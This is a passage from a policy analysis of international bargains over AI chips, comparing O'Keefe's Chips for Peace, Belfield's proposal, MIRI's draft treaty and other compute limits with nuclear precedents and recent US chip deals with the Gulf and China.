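*A* is the value of access to chips and models, *B* is the value of the shared benefits, *R* is the cost of regulation and inspections, and *O* is the value of what the state could get outside the agreement. Suppose access is worth $10 billion a year to a state, the shared benefits are worth $2 billion, and regulation costs $3 billion. The state could get only old or smuggled chips outside the agreement, worth $4 billion. Joining is worth 10 + 2 − 3 = 9 billion dollars, which is more than 4 billion, so the state joins.

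The result changes if another supplier offers chips without conditions:

| Situation | Value inside ($ billion a year) | Value outside ($ billion a year) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other supplier | 9 | 4 | Joins |
| Another supplier with slower chips | 9 | 8 | Joins, for a gain of 1 |
| Another supplier with equally good chips | 9 | 10 | Stays out |
| The same supplier, but members raise the shared benefits to 4 | 11 | 10 | Joins |

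Once the other supplier's chips are as good as the members', access to the members' chips is no longer an advantage, so the shared benefits alone have to outweigh the burden of regulation.

The other supplier also weakens the threat of expulsion. Suppose a member saves $3 billion by ignoring the rules for a year, and expulsion lasts five years. If there is no other supplier, expulsion costs it 5 × (9 − 4) = $25 billion, so cheating doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught is above 3/25, or 12%. If it can buy the slower chips elsewhere, expulsion costs only $5 billion, and inspections would need a better than 60% chance of catching it to have the same effect.

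For now, Huawei makes too few chips to supply many foreign customers. But Chinese companies publish the weights of good models, which a country can run on chips it already owns. In August 2026, Amprazis reported in *Άρχισαν τα ίδια οι ΗΠΑ* on a leaked document about American pressure on allies over Chinese AI models. Such pressure suggests that officials see those models as a real alternative.

With these numbers, a state could also join voluntarily and still end up worse off. Before the agreement, it could buy the same chips on the open market without conditions, and that access was worth $10 billion. It accepts $9 billion only because the members have cut off chip sales to everyone outside the agreement. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn of this kind of coercion, in which leading states restrict a technology that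 would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restrictions. To leave the state no worse off than before, the shared benefits must at least equal the cost of regulation. The state also gains from a lower risk of catastrophe, but it would get much of that gain without joining.

The leading states need a reason to join too. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary from Harvard's law and technology journal that largely supports the proposal, raises the objection that if the United States shares its most advanced technology, other countries might contribute nothing in return, or even use the technology against it. The commentary answers that an early American offer could stop China from making a similar one and building an alliance around it. Leading states may also gain customers, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), and a catastrophe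 that starts in another country could still reach the United States. These are good reasons to let other countries use American models, but much weaker reasons to give them the weights.

### The nuclear and Cold War precedents

O'Keefe drew on several older arrangements, none of which combined all three of his commitments in the same form.

| Arrangement | What members accept | What they get | Who checks |
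|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace, from 1953 | Peaceful use of the equipment they receive | Civilian nuclear technology | The supplier, and later the IAEA |
| IAEA, founded in 1957 | Safeguards on nuclear facilities and materials | Help with civilian nuclear technology | The IAEA's inspectors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970 | No nuclear weapons, except in the five states that already had them | Civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks | The IAEA |
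| COCOM, 1949–1994 | Joint limits on exports to the Soviet bloc | A common front against a rival | The members themselves |
| Chips for Peace, proposed in 2024 | Safety rules at home and joint export controls | Chips, models and shared benefits | A central organisation and other members |

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the closest precedent for the third commitment. Its members kept lists of technologies that they wouldn't sell to communist countries. It worked by informal consensus, and critics complained that enforcement was weak and that members applied the lists differently. O'Keefe suggests that Chips for Peace could at first look much like a new COCOM. That would be the easiest start, since the United States and its allies already coordinate controls on chips. But other countries would then face the restrictions before they saw any benefits.

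*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the NPT contains the political and legal promises and the IAEA checks them. The IAEA also has a "dual mandate" to spread civilian nuclear technology and to keep its help from serving military purposes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes the same mandate for an AI agency and replies to critics who call the IAEA a failure. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but its inspections are now extensive, and it has 178 member states. An AI agency could also start small, but frontier models change within months, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

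### India's 1974 test

Canada supplied India with a research reactor called CIRUS in the 1950s. According to Abraham and Ramana, India promised to use the reactor and everything it produced only for peaceful purposes. The United States provided the reactor's heavy water on similar terms. CIRUS started up in 1960, and on 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor.

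The suppliers had foreseen the problem. A State Department cable from the day of the test, Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), records that the United States had told India in 1970 how it interpreted the promise. Firstpost reports that Indian nuclear officials had insisted they could use their plutonium for a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and that the United States rejected this in its note. According to the cable, Canada's nuclear regulator believed in 1972 that someone could easily divert enough material for a first device and explain the gap as scrap or processing losses. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards on the reactor as lax.

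India lost much of the foreign technical help that had sustained its civilian nuclear programme, according to the National Security Archive. But it kept the reactor, the plutonium and the knowledge of how to build a bomb.

India had never joined the NPT, so its nuclear test is evidence not about that treaty's inspections but about what happens when a supplier hands over a lasting asset under a vague promise it can hardly check. A promise to use chips only for "safe" AI would be at least as vague. O'Keefe recognises this danger and says shared benefits must be useful to the recipient without letting it keep assets such as chips and model weights if it leaves the agreement.

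Chips are somewhat better than reactors in this respect, because they last only a few years. Suppose a country leaves with 100,000 H100s. With 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization, they can do in a month:

100,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (2.59 × 10⁶) ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Two years later, the country would be far behind the leading developers. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a month of training on the same chips would produce a model that would take 9 times as much compute to train today, or about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is probably more than the largest training runs of 2026 used. The chips would matter less in a race with the leaders, but they could train increasingly dangerous models for as long as they worked.

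Chip factories last much longer than chips. A country could join the agreement, build a chip industry with other members' machines and then leave. The commentary on a draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It therefore recommends stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips. Model weights are riskier still, because they never wear out and the country could copy them.

### How chips differ from enriched uranium

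O'Keefe calls the comparison between AI chips and highly enriched uranium imperfect, mainly because chips have far more harmless uses. Uranium's main uses are weapons and energy, and few people have reason to want it. A country without AI chips would fall behind in medicine, business and science. Denying chips is therefore a stronger threat than denying uranium, but also does more harm to innocent people.

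Uranium is radioactive, so border guards can detect it with the right equipment, while a smuggled chip gives off no radiation. The amount of highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb is also fairly stable, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

Chips and nuclear material differ most in what they produce. A model's weights, unlike a nuclear weapon, can be copied, so someone who steals them can run as many copies as their chips allow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, notes that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it shows which nuclear policies wouldn't work for AI. Export controls on chips wouldn't stop a member from letting its companies publish the weights of dangerous models, so members' domestic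 safety rules would have to cover publication too.

### What poorer states would get

O'Keefe offers some options for how members could share the benefits, but doesn't specify which they would use. He wants the countries that would receive the benefits to help design the programme from the start. The table lists these options and adds what a country would keep if it left the agreement.

| Benefit | What the country keeps if it leaves |
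|---|---|
| Subsidised use of models on a foreign company's servers | Nothing |
| Reserved computing capacity in a foreign data centre | Nothing |
| A local data centre for running models | The chips, for as long as they work |
| Help with adapting models to local languages and needs | What its people have learned |
| Training for engineers and officials | Their skills |
| Cash | Whatever it has already received |

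The supplier can withdraw the first two options at any time, which makes them the safest for the supplier and the riskiest for the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to depend on foreign models for its economy and public services, and that the supplier could then threaten to cut it off unless it changed its policies. A local data centre gives the country more independence, but the members lose more if the country leaves.

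A local centre that only runs models is a reasonable compromise. O'Keefe points out that running models requires far fewer chips in one place than training them does. A country with 1,000 H100s could serve many users, but at 40% utilization it would need about four years to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

Poorer countries have good reasons to doubt such promises. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Sastry and colleagues mention the Nagoya Protocol, under which companies and researchers are supposed to share the benefits they get from another country's plants, animals and microbes. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, reply that poorer countries have rarely received much in return for their genetic resources. They suggest that countries with large markets, such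 as India, use their bargaining power to demand better terms on AI.

Falling prices may also make some benefits worthless. Subsidised use of last year's models would save a country very little, because the price of a given capability drops so quickly. To offer a real saving, the members would have to share recent models, which are also the most dangerous to share. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues, and a cable or a power line may help them more than a better model.

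O'Keefe also takes seriously the charge that the plan is a new form of colonialism, in which the United States and its allies decide who may develop AI. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he replied that the present course is unjust too, because rich countries will get most of the gains while everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe. He therefore treats generous benefit-sharing as essential to the plan. He also repeated a saying that countries get a hospital when China comes and a lecture when the United States does. Benefit-sharing is a fair answer in principle, but nobody has promised the money for it.

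O'Keefe acknowledges that arms control agreements have often been underfunded. France's national AI commission has recommended a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest. That would buy around 15,000 to 17,000 H100s at their original price, not counting buildings or electricity. This is about a third of what a single middle-tier country could have imported under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes larger and steadier funding through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. One government would find it harder to withdraw such a fund in a dispute, although the main contributors could still stop paying.

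### Whether members would keep their promises

O'Keefe assumes that private companies do most frontier development and that governments regulate them in good faith. These assumptions may not stay true. A government that builds its own models for military or intelligence purposes would have to enforce the rules on itself and admit foreign inspectors to some of its most secret sites. O'Keefe raises this problem but offers no solution.

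The NPT dealt with a similar problem by letting five states keep their weapons. Dennis and colleagues say the resulting inequality has become more contentious. An exemption for military AI would cause the same resentment, and it could leave some of the most dangerous models outside the agreement. The agreement might still be worth having for commercial models, but its members couldn't claim to have stopped a race between governments.

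Governments may also be lenient towards their largest AI companies, which bring in taxes and strengthen national security. Peer review by other members could help, because their own companies lose business when a competitor escapes the rules. The same motive could lead members to make false accusations, so the central organisation would need enough expertise to judge the claims itself.

The United States would be much harder to expel than a small country because it designs most of the chips. It depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make them, so the other members together could in theory do it great damage. But Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on American military protection and are unlikely to try.

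American reliability is a problem even if nobody breaks the safety rules. Suppose the suppliers keep their promises with probability *p*. If they break them, the state falls back on the outside offer but has already paid for the regulation. It then joins only if:

*p* × (*A* + *B* − *O*) > *R*

With the earlier numbers, *p* has to be above 37.5% if there is no other supplier, and above 75% if the slower chips are available elsewhere. The true thresholds are probably higher, because a country that had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before, as Dennis and colleagues warn.

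The recent American record would not inspire much confidence. After abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, the government approved sales of H200 chips to China for a 25% fee while asking partners to coordinate their export controls through Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains. An analyst quoted by the think tank CEPA described the policy as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." O'Keefe suggests that members adopt procedures to restrain the most powerful among them, but this would require the United States to give up the freedom to act unilaterally, which it has used repeatedly.

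*The Open-Weight Paradox* is more optimistic. It points out that export controls already work by conditional access, citing the deal under which Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue. It argues that requiring safety measures instead would extend the same logic and open more markets to chip companies. The deal does show that the US government can attach conditions to chip sales, but so far it has asked for money, which is much easier to check than safety.

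### China as a member or a target

O'Keefe's plan starts with a group that excludes China. The group would use its control of the supply chain to stop outsiders from building high-risk models. He acknowledges that the agreement would be much weaker if China developed its own chip industry and did not join.

JOLT Digest's commentary reaches a similar conclusion by considering which countries to invite. Admitting everyone could put sensitive technology in adversaries' hands, but excluding countries that later learn to make their own chips could produce rival blocs and a new cold war. The commentary recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they don't share American values. China is the obvious example, so this advice is hard to reconcile with an agreement led by democracies.

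If invited to join an agreement that left the best chips and models in American hands, China could reasonably raise the same objection the Soviet Union had to the Baruch Plan. Under that plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

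In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue for a direct deal between the US and Chinese governments. They think export controls have slowed China but can only delay its getting very powerful AI, and that both countries share an interest in preventing AI-assisted attacks and the loss of human control. The United States could keep competing while assuring China that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine the Chinese government. Each side would probably check the other's promises by tracking compute.

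A deal with China would need different incentives from O'Keefe's. China already has a large AI industry, so it would gain little from cheap access to American models, and it would have much more to lose from foreign inspections than a small country would. The most valuable things the United States could offer are advanced chips, relief from controls on chipmaking machines, and limits on its own AI development. The first two would help a rival, and the third would require American companies to accept the same inspections as Chinese ones.

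The United States will also be able to ask for less as time passes. Chinese developers value American chips highly now because they are short of chips, but they will value them less as Huawei's output grows. None of the main conditions on current H200 sales requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

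## Other proposed and actual bargains over chips

O'Keefe's plan would leave most AI development legal. Several other proposals would ban training runs above a fixed size and offer states a different reason to join, the assurance that their rivals have stopped too. Governments have also made deals over chips, but they asked mainly for money, investment and protection against smuggling.

### Belfield's four institutions

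Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, set out a plan close to O'Keefe's in September 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes four institutions that would support one another:

1. **Domestic regulation.** Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run and, in time, submit a risk assessment or wait for approval. A company that refused could not build up a large stock of leading chips.
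2. **An International AI Agency.** It would develop common safeguards and check that each country's rules met them.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would not export large quantities of leading chips to a country that had failed the agency's checks.
4. **An allied partnership.** The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training together, in heavily guarded facilities.

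The bargain in the Secure Chips Agreement copies the nuclear treaty's rule of exporting only to states that accept inspections. A country that lost access to chips could regain it by coming back into compliance. Belfield expects the threat of losing access to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough to stay competitive.

Only the governments that control the supply chain would have to take an active part. Belfield thinks they would take part because a "compute haven" with no safety rules would undercut their own companies, much as a tax haven does. A chip registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Today that list would leave out Oracle and SpaceXAI, which also have very large numbers of chips.

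Belfield concedes that such an agreement would encourage smuggling, training methods that need less compute, and new chip industries outside the group. It would also divide the world into countries that may buy chips and countries that may not, which importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could resent. Belfield replies that export controls already had these effects, and that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. That answer was reasonable in 2024, but it is weaker now that the United States is considering selling H200s to China without asking for safety measures, since a country that can get chips for a fee has little reason to accept inspections for them.

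Members of the allied partnership would write the safety standards, decide who could buy chips and build the most powerful models themselves. Excluded countries would therefore find it hard to believe that the standards were only about safety.

### Four limits on training

The other plans would restrict everyone's training, including that of their own members. Koopmanschap and Barten collected most of the limits in this table:

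| Proposal | Training banned above | Training monitored, registered or licensed above | Computing speed banned above | Clusters under special rules above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² FLOP | No limit | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, but only as an example | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
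| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10²⁵ FLOP figure from Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* as a ban, but that paper mentions it only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. A governing body would choose the actual limit, and a panel of experts would revise it.

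The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of up to a thousand. The largest training runs of 2026 probably used around 10²⁷ FLOP, so a cap at that level would hold developers roughly where they are. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would send them back years, since DeepSeek's V3, a model from late 2024, used about three times that much. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its members already had, and that the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships to comply.

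They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect and that current models are already very capable. *Taking control* (2023), which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, called for the same global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, about the amount used to train ChatGPT at the time, with a multinational consortium to enforce it. Miotti's later plan sets the cap a thousand times higher. Governments would find that easier to accept, but it protects them less if training below the cap turns out to be dangerous.

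### Why a training limit needs a cluster limit

A ban on training runs is hard to enforce if people can own large clusters that nobody watches. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored building. With 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s have a combined peak of 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the time they need to reach the ban is:

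10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

The owner of a small unregistered cluster could in theory break the ban, but would have to run it continuously for five years. Using 8-bit numbers would cut this to two and a half years, because the treaty counts each operation in full whatever its bit length. Finishing sooner would take a larger cluster, which the treaty would require the owner to declare.

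The registration threshold matches the training limit much less closely for existing models. Developers have published the weights of many powerful models, which can't be recalled, so the treaty limits further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP. The same 16 H100s would reach that limit in six months, or three with 8-bit numbers. A group with half a million dollars' worth of chips could therefore exceed the limit by training for longer, without owning a cluster it had to register.

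Better algorithms would also stop the two limits from matching. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then by the end of the second year 16 H100s could do in under seven months what takes them five years today. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make AI training more efficient or undermine verification. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, and propose checking on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

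By the same calculation, a cluster at Miotti's speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 5,000 H100s at 8-bit precision) would need almost eight years at 40% utilization to reach the training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP that Miotti's and Aguirre's plans share. At Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, it would take nine and a half months. Miotti's speed limit would give inspectors years to notice a forbidden run, while Aguirre's plan relies much more on controls in the chips themselves.

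### A treaty run by two governments

The draft treaty puts an Executive Council above a technical body that tracks chips and approves training. The Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body's director could lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

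Members would have 120 days to move all their larger clusters into declared buildings and hand over a register of the chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. The inspectors would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

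This gives the two governments enormous power over everyone else. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks. A university in Brazil could therefore need permission from both Washington and Beijing for a fairly modest experiment. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty could help authoritarian governments, but argue that a race to build superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

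The Council's voting rules also look like a weakness. The Council approves short-notice "challenge" inspections of suspected sites, and its proactive decisions need consensus. Read literally, these rules would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty partly makes up for this by supporting each country's independent intelligence work, but if one country blocked an inspection, the other would be left with only its suspicions.

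Treaty members would keep the AI they already have, and only they could own large clusters or chip factories. The main reward is that nobody else may build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. How much a government values that depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence would be. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. A government that put the risk at one in a thousand, or expected to win the race, would mainly see that the treaty stopped it from training better models and let foreigners into its data centres.

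The draft acknowledges that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and that the treaty would cost the United States its lead. It estimates that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before Chinese companies caught up. That is a good argument for a joint agreement, but it also means either side would have little time to respond if the other broke it.

### The pause button

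Al Ramiah and colleagues want a system that could stop large training runs whenever governments agreed to. Their paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combines 11 existing ideas, including chip registries, offline licences and identity checks on cloud customers. It assigns each one a rule, a way to enforce it and a way to check compliance.

The proposal's most unusual feature is a limit on global AI chip production. Governments would give each manufacturer a quota and adjust it as risks and demand changed. The paper compares this to the quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for the production of controlled medicines. Very few companies would need to comply, and inspectors could check factories' records. But a quota would restrict hospitals and weather forecasters along with developers of dangerous AI, and it would make existing chips more valuable to smugglers.

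The proposal also includes a method for updating the training limit. Experts would run a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier ones. This avoids relying on tests for particular dangers, which can't reveal dangers nobody has thought of. But the limit would always be somewhat behind, because experts would lower it only after someone had trained the more efficient model.

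Under "model locking", chips would encrypt a trained model's weights, and the developer could use them elsewhere only after an oversight body had released the key. This would help protect against theft and hasty publication, but it wouldn't stop the developer from misusing the model on its own approved machines.

### Licences for developers and chips

Two plans rely more on licences. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Countries would first pass their own laws, then build international institutions to keep the rules in force, and only afterwards work on powerful AI that people can control. Koopmanschap and Barten report that developers would also need a licence to modify a finished model in a way that increased its capabilities, regardless of how many FLOP the change used. That could cover improvements that use too little compute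 to reach a threshold, but someone would have to judge which modifications count. The plan also depends on national regulators being independent of politicians, which is difficult to imagine in China.

Anthony Aguirre's March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes that the United States act alone at first. Under the plan in its *Appendixes*, the government would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they didn't follow. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. Most American-designed chips are made in Taiwan, so a Chinese developer with no American business could fall outside all three groups.

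Keep the Future Human proposes that, within a year, developers would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Any cluster above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 500 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor could license a small amount of training or inference at a time, and could then switch a model off by refusing the next licence. An international agency would later receive the usage reports too, and could raise or lower the compute caps. Members would get technical support, and export controls would keep the best hardware from non-members.

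Aguirre counts compute more strictly than any current law does. A model's total includes every computation that could have affected it, back to the point where a person made a significant contribution. For a distilled model, that includes the training of its teacher. The student model in the earlier example would have a total of about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 1.08 × 10²⁵ under the European Commission's rules. Aguirre's method closes a loophole, but a developer that trained on text from someone else's model would often have no way of knowing how much compute went into that model.

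### What each side gives and gets

| Plan | What a state gives | What it gets | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Safety rules that an international agency has checked, and chip tracking | The right to import leading chips | No new chips until it complies |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, some AI research and secrecy about its clusters | Rivals' restraint, and continued use of today's AI | Diplomacy, then sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
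| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Large training runs, and a say in how many chips its factories make | A halt that binds others too | Revoked licences, disabled chips and trade sanctions |
| Miotti and colleagues | Freedom to train without a licence | Twenty years without superintelligence | Loss of the licence, and possibly a remote shutdown |
| Aguirre | Large training runs and unmetered computing | Access to hardware, and technical support | The governor withholds permission to compute |

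Only Belfield's plan is mainly an exchange of chips for safety. The other plans offer reluctant states access to chips to persuade them to join, but for the leading powers they work more like arms control, in which each side gives something up because the other does.

The penalties in these bargains also suit different opponents. Withholding chips or licences would work against a small country or a company, provided the technology was secure, but would do little to a government with its own factories. Scher and colleagues address that case most directly, since they would ultimately let members disrupt a project by any means available to them. This threat might deter a weak state, but against a nuclear power it could start the sort of conflict the treaty was meant to prevent.

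*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* objects that international proposals, including those of Belfield and Al Ramiah, depend on technology that isn't yet good enough, such as chips that reliably meter themselves. The objection also applies to Aguirre's governor, but it matters less for the MIRI treaty, which would start with inspectors stationed permanently at data centres and add chip-based methods when they became available. That treaty could take effect sooner, but only if governments accepted far more intrusion.

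### The Gulf agreements

In the deals that governments have actually made, the buyers offered something other than safety. The United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership in May 2025, and plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to a White House fact sheet from that month, the UAE promised to pay for American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to guard against the diversion of American technology. Reuters reported that a preliminary version of the deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

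That November, the US Commerce Department gave its first large approvals to local companies, allowing G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. If a GB300 is about as fast as a B200 with 8-bit numbers, each company's full share equals some 80,000 H100s. That is more than a middle-tier country could have imported by the end of 2027 under the standard allocation in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. At 40% utilization, either company's full share could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three weeks.

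The published terms deal with who may use the chips and where they may go. They don't require either company to test its models for dangerous capabilities or to stay below a training limit. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, an earlier private deal, came slightly closer to such a requirement. The two companies gave the American and UAE governments binding assurances about the "secure, trusted, and responsible" development of AI. "Responsible" could cover safety tests, but the term is too vague for an inspector to check compliance.

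These agreements still support part of the case for conditional access. The buyers accepted reporting duties and new security rules and agreed to distance themselves from Chinese suppliers, all of which O'Keefe and Belfield's proposals would also require. A government that can demand an audit of where chips are could also demand an audit of what they are used to train. The Gulf states might resist a training audit, because it would reveal more about their plans and the United States hasn't offered them anything in return.

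### A share of the revenue from China

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. President Trump set the share at 25% when he allowed sales of the H200 there that December. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026, the government imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China because an American laboratory has to test them first.

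Like the other conditions on these sales, the laboratory tests have nothing to do with the safety of the models that buyers will train.

A revenue share also gives the government a different incentive than a safety condition would. The government loses money on every chip it refuses to license, whereas a supplier that sold chips in return for safety tests would lose nothing by refusing a buyer who failed them. The American seller makes the payment, and it does not change how the Chinese buyer behaves.

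The US State Department launched Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain coalition, in December 2025 to secure supplies ranging from minerals and energy to chips and AI infrastructure. Its membership is closer than its purpose to what Belfield's agreement would need. Several members make essential parts or machines, so they could in principle agree to sell chips only to countries with safety rules. For now, they cooperate to protect the supply chain from rivals and shortages.

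### Where diplomacy stands

Official talks between the United States and China have so far dealt with principles rather than hardware. The two governments held their first meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each side can make that promise without letting anyone count its chips, which is probably one reason they could agree on it.

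International texts that mention compute usually treat it as something countries should have more of. The United Nations' Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, includes it among the resources that developing countries need for AI. China's July 2025 action plan on global AI governance calls for more computing infrastructure and common technical standards for it. Neither document limits training or calls for countries to declare their clusters. A negotiator could still use them as a starting point, because a promise to share computing power raises the question of who may use it and for what.

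In the most recent proposal, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The announced subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, but do not include a limit on compute.

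If governments agreed to let outsiders examine frontier developers, the examiners could also ask how much compute each model had taken and compare the answer with the developer's hardware records. This would resemble the early stage of the MIRI plan, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and introduces the bans later.

The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, so it covers almost all the important players in making AI chips except Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest handling Taiwan as nuclear inspectors do. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.
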